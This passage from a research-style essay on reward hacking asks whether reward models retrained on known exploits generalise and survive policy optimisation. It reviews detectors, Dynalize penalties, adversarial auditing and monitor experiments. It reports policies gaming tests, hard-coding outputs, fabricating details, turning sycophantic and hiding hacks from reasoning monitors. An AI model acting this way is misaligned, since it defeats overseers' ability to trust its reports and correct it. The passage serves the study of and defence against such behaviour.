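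The detector also became more confident in some of its remaining mistakes. The average loss, −ln P, rose from 0.55 to 1.37, even though the detector's ranking improved. A reward model with the same problem would give a few exploits very high scores, and a policy needs to find only one of them.

Changing the format as well removed the benefit. Detectors trained on free-form responses reached an AUC of 0.997 on other free-form responses but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, where the untrained model scored 0.587. Training on multiple choice gave almost perfect detection on multiple choice but lowered the AUC on free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.492. Some of the multiple-choice questions tested for agreement with the user's opinion regardless of the facts, which doesn't occur in the free-form set, so the kind of behaviour changed along with the format.

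The training method may explain part of the drop on School of Reward Hacks. The detectors had learned to answer only yes or no. When Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a detector that reasoned before giving a probability, the AUC on the same left-out dataset rose by 0.018. That gain isn't statistically significant, but the large drop did not recur.

These experiments hold out a dataset rather than an exploit family. Several of the datasets include test gaming, so the same exploit could appear in both the training data and the held-out data, while copied essays or invented citations might appear in neither. The experiments also train a classifier on individual transcripts instead of a reward model on matched pairs.

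### Leaving out one family

A direct test would train a reward model on two of the three exploit families and test it on the third, leaving out each family in turn. For example, the model could be trained on test-gamed and fabricated responses, mixed with ordinary preference pairs, and tested on copied responses like the peat-bog answer. The input would have to include the source passage, test files or cited reports during both training and testing. Otherwise, the model might fail only because it lacked the evidence.

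Each round needs at least three reward models with the same base and the same number of training pairs. One trains on the two families. A second gets extra ordinary pairs in place of the exploits and shows how much the model could already do. A third also trains on the left-out family and shows how much it could have learned. Suppose that these models rank 66%, 58% and 90% of the copied pairs correctly, in that order. The share of the possible gain that transferred is then

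$$\frac{66-58}{90-58} = 25\%$$

Without the second model, a reader might mistake all 66% for transfer, as could happen with Master-RM if there were no comparison model. The third model is needed to tell whether copying was hard to learn only from the other families or hard to learn in general.

The test, like the training data, should include honest look-alikes. Each copied pair could have a partner pair whose prompt asks for a quotation, so that the verbatim copy should win. The model would get credit only for ranking both pairs correctly. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time, while a model that always preferred fresh wording would never earn it, because it would rank the quotation pair incorrectly. With 400 such double tests, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%. Test-gamed and fabricated pairs also need partners in which the honest look-alike should win.

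Surface quality is harder to match across exploit families than within one. A classifier trained on length, formatting and common words should fail to separate the test pairs, which come from the third family, both when it has trained on other pairs from that family and when it has trained only on the two training families. The second check matters because the reward model could use the same surface features as a shortcut. For the same reason, the test exploits need a different writer from the training ones. CriticGPT's weakness on rare types of error is a good reason to add a second test set of exploits, taken from the records of policies that cheated unprompted.

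The three rounds may well give different results. Copied and fabricated responses are both prose with a source to check, while gamed tests are code, and the exploit detector that Beigi and colleagues built transferred worst between gamed code and other exploits. If the model did poorly only when the code exploits were left out, it would have learned something about how prose uses its sources rather than a general idea of cheating. Each round also needs several training runs. In the experiments by Quan and colleagues, the AUC on School of Reward Hacks had a standard deviation of 0.055 across three runs, so a small transfer effect in a single run could easily be noise.

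Much of the material for such a test already exists, though not in the right form. Terminal Wrench has thousands of trajectories that game their tests, but no honest trajectories matched to them. The legal pairs in *HARVE* are matched, but only 18 of the training pairs have invented cases. Somebody would have to write most of the copied pairs and nearly all of the look-alikes from scratch.

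## Does a retrained reward model hold up when a policy is optimized against it?

Retraining a reward model on known exploits can reduce reward hacking, but hasn't eliminated it in experiments so far. Policies trained against the retrained models have kept some of the old exploits and found others. How much retraining helps seems to depend on how hard developers optimise the policy and how many other exploits the policy could find.

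### Selection during training

A fixed test counts the exploits that a reward model rejects. Policy training depends on the ones it misses, because the training algorithm makes those more common. The standard objective, the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution. If the starting policy writes a response y with probability π<sub>0</sub>(y), the policy that does best on the objective writes it with probability

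$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the drift penalty. A small β means strong optimisation.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain an invented citation and 0.1% are copied. Both kinds score 2, while honest responses score 1. After a developer retrains the reward model on invented citations, responses that contain them score 0, but copied responses still score 2. The new model catches 10 out of 11 exploits in a fixed sample from the starting policy.

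With β = 0.5, exploits make up 7.6% of the trained policy's responses under the old reward model and 0.9% under the new one, so retraining helps about as much as the fixed test suggests. With β = 0.1, the shares are 99.6% and 95.7%. At this lower β, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, so copying grows from one response in a thousand to nearly all of them.

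Real training usually ends before reaching this solution, and it can reinforce only exploits that the policy writes. In batches of 512 responses, an exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per response would turn up about every other step, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance might never appear.

The kind of mistake a grader makes matters as well as the number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to learn. The researchers also found that among four language-model judges that had scored about equally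 on a fixed test, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

### Retraining on discovered habits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) tests retraining most directly. The researchers, most of them at the company Sword Health, trained a policy built on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was a proprietary Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They estimated true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

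Under the original reward model, the policy's MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a companion run, a language model had listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked. By the end of training, more than 90% of the policy's replies to new conversations showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

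Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 preference pairs from responses that policies had written during training. The preferred response in each pair had none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected response to the same prompt had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original.

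When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the new model, reward hacking returned. The MindEval rating rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. A language model listed 15 bad habits under the new reward model, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the original 20. One was ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night.", almost the opposite of the padding that dominated the first list. Another was asking patients what they had noticed during an exercise they hadn't yet tried.

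Some of the old habits were still there. Both lists include repeating the patient's words at length, over-explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion, and "stacked multi-part questions," which has the same name on both. The second list doesn't show how common each habit was, so the old ones may have become rarer.

How the researchers built the pairs could explain part of this failure. The original reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so any unlisted habit it overrated could end up in them. The two replies in each pair were also written separately instead of by minimal editing, so they differed in many ways. Most of the listed habits make a reply longer, so the new model may have learned to favour short replies. That would fit the appearance of "Night.", though the researchers didn't test it.

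Some of the habits are also hard to express in a preference pair. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply has no information about how often the policy uses the same opening elsewhere. Baldo and colleagues tried training on conversations with up to four of the policy's own replies, so that the reward model's input included earlier ones, but reward hacking still occurred.

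The experiment covered one round of retraining in one domain, used a reward model that outsiders can't inspect, and had no control model trained on 15,000 extra ordinary pairs. Most importantly for surface-preserving exploits, the rejected responses showed stylistic habits taken from real outputs, and the pairs weren't matched for surface quality. An invented trial is a fault even if it appears only once, and a reward model given the evidence might learn to reject it more reliably than it learned to reject "Okay". The result is strong evidence that one round of retraining can fail, but weaker evidence that carefully matched exploit pairs would fail too.

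### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' preferred remedy, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses and their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above average for their prompt, and can add one penalty to a list if it finds the habit under at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list. At step t, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

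$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where r<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, B<sub>t</sub> is the current list, and h<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise. The experiments used λ = 0.5, so each habit costs half a point. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one response scores 2 because it uses an exploit and the other 15 score 1, so the exploit leads the average by 0.94. A penalty of 0.5 cuts that lead to 0.47, and training still reinforces the exploit, but half as strongly. A second penalty removes the lead. A fixed penalty can therefore be too small to stop an exploit that raises the reward a lot.

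Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and on short stories. For stories they used a public reward model trained on human preferences, and rated the results from 0 to 100 with a creative-writing benchmark, EQ-Bench. The table shows the benchmark ratings:

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, peak | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
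| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Ratings still slipped from their peak under Dynalize, but by much less in counselling and about 40% as much in stories. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results, which could have favoured the method, so the researchers had two other language models rate the counselling conversations. Dynalize was still ahead near the end of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points in those ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. No people rated the conversations or stories. Dynalize also did better than the reward model alone when used with the retrained reward model.

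Dynalize can act on an exploit only after it has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered them. The language models that write and apply the penalties would also need access to the sources to recognise an invented trial, as any grader would.

A penalty can also hide the signs of an exploit without reducing the exploit itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over a small training run, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks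 that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar effect. Both cases concern penalties on written reasoning, not reward models trained on exploits, so their figures don't measure how well retraining works. But a reward model that learns to penalise admissions of cheating could create the same incentive, which is another reason to delete those admissions from the rejected responses in exploit pairs.

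### A detector trained against an attacker

Beigi and colleagues compared retraining with a separate exploit detector. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), trains two models while the reward model stays fixed. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores, and a small network called the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuine responses. The Auditor's input is h, the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response at the layer just before the score.

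The Auditor's output A(h) is its estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \ln A(h) - \beta_H D$$

where R is the reward model's score, D measures drift from the starting policy, and λ<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>H</sub> are weights. If λ<sub>A</sub> is 1 and an exploit scores 2, the Hacker gets about 1.9 when the Auditor gives it a 90% chance of being genuine, but −0.3 when the Auditor gives it 10%, ignoring drift. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that fool both the reward model and the Auditor, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's new responses.

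A high-scoring response from the Hacker might really be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose negative examples. They use the labelled pair for the same prompt and calculate

$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares two directions inside the reward model, the one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the one from the rejected response to the Hacker's response. It is 1 when the directions match exactly.

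Suppose the rejected response scores 0.5, the preferred one 1.5 and the Hacker's 3.5, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, because the Hacker seems to have improved the response in the usual way. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the response is a strong candidate for an exploit. These labels are informed guesses, since an unusual but excellent response could also get a high S. When the researchers instead used task measurements to confirm the exploits, the average AUC was 0.80, close to the 0.82 from the formula.

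After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets how severely the gate acts. With γ = 2, a response that scores 2 keeps 1.62 if the Auditor gives it a 90% chance of being genuine, but only 0.08 at 20%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

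#### Retraining compared with gating

The researchers tested three kinds of exploit. In the sycophancy test, the policy could give up a correct answer because the user disagreed. In the length test, it could write longer responses than the task needed. In the coding test, it could hard-code outputs or alter the tests, and GPT-4 judged which programs did so. For one baseline, they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs in the ordinary way and then trained a policy against it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

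| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Gamed code (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Original, with drift penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Retrained by Adv-RM's method | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

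Retraining on the Hacker's outputs removed 73% of the rise in sycophancy and 79% of the rise in length, but only 46% of the rise in gamed code. The Auditor removed 93%, 92% and 73%, respectively. Results for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same order. 32.3% is a high rate of gaming, because the retraining data came from a policy that had deliberately searched for exploits on the same task. Beigi and colleagues don't say how much of the gaming came from old tricks that the model still rewarded and how much from new ones.

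Retraining also lowered the policy's helpfulness score in the sycophancy experiment, from 79.2 under the original reward model to 70.4. With the Auditor, the score was 78.6. The retrained reward model may have penalised some good answers that resembled the Hacker's.

The Auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model seems to come more from how it was trained than from the reason Beigi and colleagues give. The Auditor learned over many exchanges with a Hacker that kept adapting, and it only had to detect exploits, while the reward model also had to judge general quality. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, and say the Auditor does better because it acts throughout training. But the retrained reward model also scores every response, and the Auditor is frozen too by the time the final policy trains.

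Beigi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a reward model can represent an exploit without reflecting it in the score. They took 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all scored highly. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. This gap may overstate how well the Auditor recognises exploits. The genuine responses came from the preference dataset and the Auditor had trained on the Hacker's outputs as negatives, so it could partly have learned to recognise the source of a response. The lower rates of gaming in the final policy are better evidence, because they depend on what the policy learned to do.

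### Exploits outside the training domain

The Auditor's detection carried over between sycophancy and length bias, but only weakly to or from code gaming. Beigi and colleagues then used Auditors trained in one domain to gate policy training in another, this time with Llama 2 7B. An Auditor trained on length bias lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy lowered the average response length from 347 tokens to 178.

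Auditors trained on other domains may have contributed nothing to the drop in code gaming. Gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2% with an Auditor trained on sycophancy, and to 51.6% with one trained on length bias. But ARA also includes a drift penalty, and in the main experiment with the same base model, a drift penalty alone lowered gaming to 47.9%. An Auditor trained on code did slightly better than the drift penalty alone on both sycophancy (54.8% against 57.6%) and length (246 tokens against 271).

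Exploits also spread between domains. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy trained on code will develop only code exploits. In these experiments, exploiting spread to code more clearly than detecting exploits did.

Wong and colleagues tested something closer to fabricated responses. Their policy wrote short biographies of famous people and could get a higher reward by adding false details. A probe trained on data from other tasks had found 68% of the relevant cases in its training data, but it found only about 30% of the exploits that emerged as the policy trained. Even with several improvements to the training setup, the probe reduced fabrication only slightly. A stronger language-model judge, set to flag more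 responses, suppressed fabrication completely. The judge had probably learned enough about famous people to detect false details, but it wouldn't have that advantage with obscure citations.

None of these experiments retrained a reward model on one exploit family and then optimised a policy against it that could use a different family. The Auditor and the probe are detectors, so they give only indirect evidence about what a reward model would learn.

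### One round or several

Adv-RM's search stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, whereas Baldo and colleagues' policy was still finding exploits after one round. These results are compatible because the two searches had different goals. Adv-RM looks only for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can stop finding them while exploits that both models overrate remain. Baldo and colleagues' policy needed only a high score from one reward model.

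Beigi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Retraining a reward model with Adv-RM's method lowered code gaming from 56.9% to 36.4%, so the model became more robust but a policy could still exploit it. The length of training matters too. Adv-RM's retraining let a policy improve for longer, which is useful if developers stop in time, but that result doesn't show what would happen if they continued.

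Retraining can work well when the policy has few other exploits to find. Wong and colleagues' coding task had one known loophole. They trained a probe on outputs from three runs in which the policy had cheated, then used it in seven new runs with the data in a different order. The probe suppressed the cheating, although the policy's internal representations began to shift in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Counselling offers many more ways to score well without helping the patient, so removing one exploit leaves many others.

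Whether repeated rounds of retraining would eventually succeed depends on how much rarer the remaining exploits are than the ones already removed. In the earlier example, suppose the starting policy had a long series of exploits, each a tenth as common as the one before, and each round removed the most common one left. With β = 0.1, exploits would still make up 96% of the trained policy's responses after one round and 71% after two, so retraining would seem to be failing, but their share would then fall to 20% after three rounds and 2% after four.

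That calculation assumes retraining never creates a new exploit or brings back an old one. The curt replies under Baldo and colleagues' new reward model suggest it can create new ones. To keep old exploits from returning, developers can retain examples from earlier rounds, as ARA does when it trains the Auditor on a mix of the Hacker's current and past responses. Each round would also need a new policy optimization run against the latest reward model, since exploits collected from an older policy may no longer score highly.
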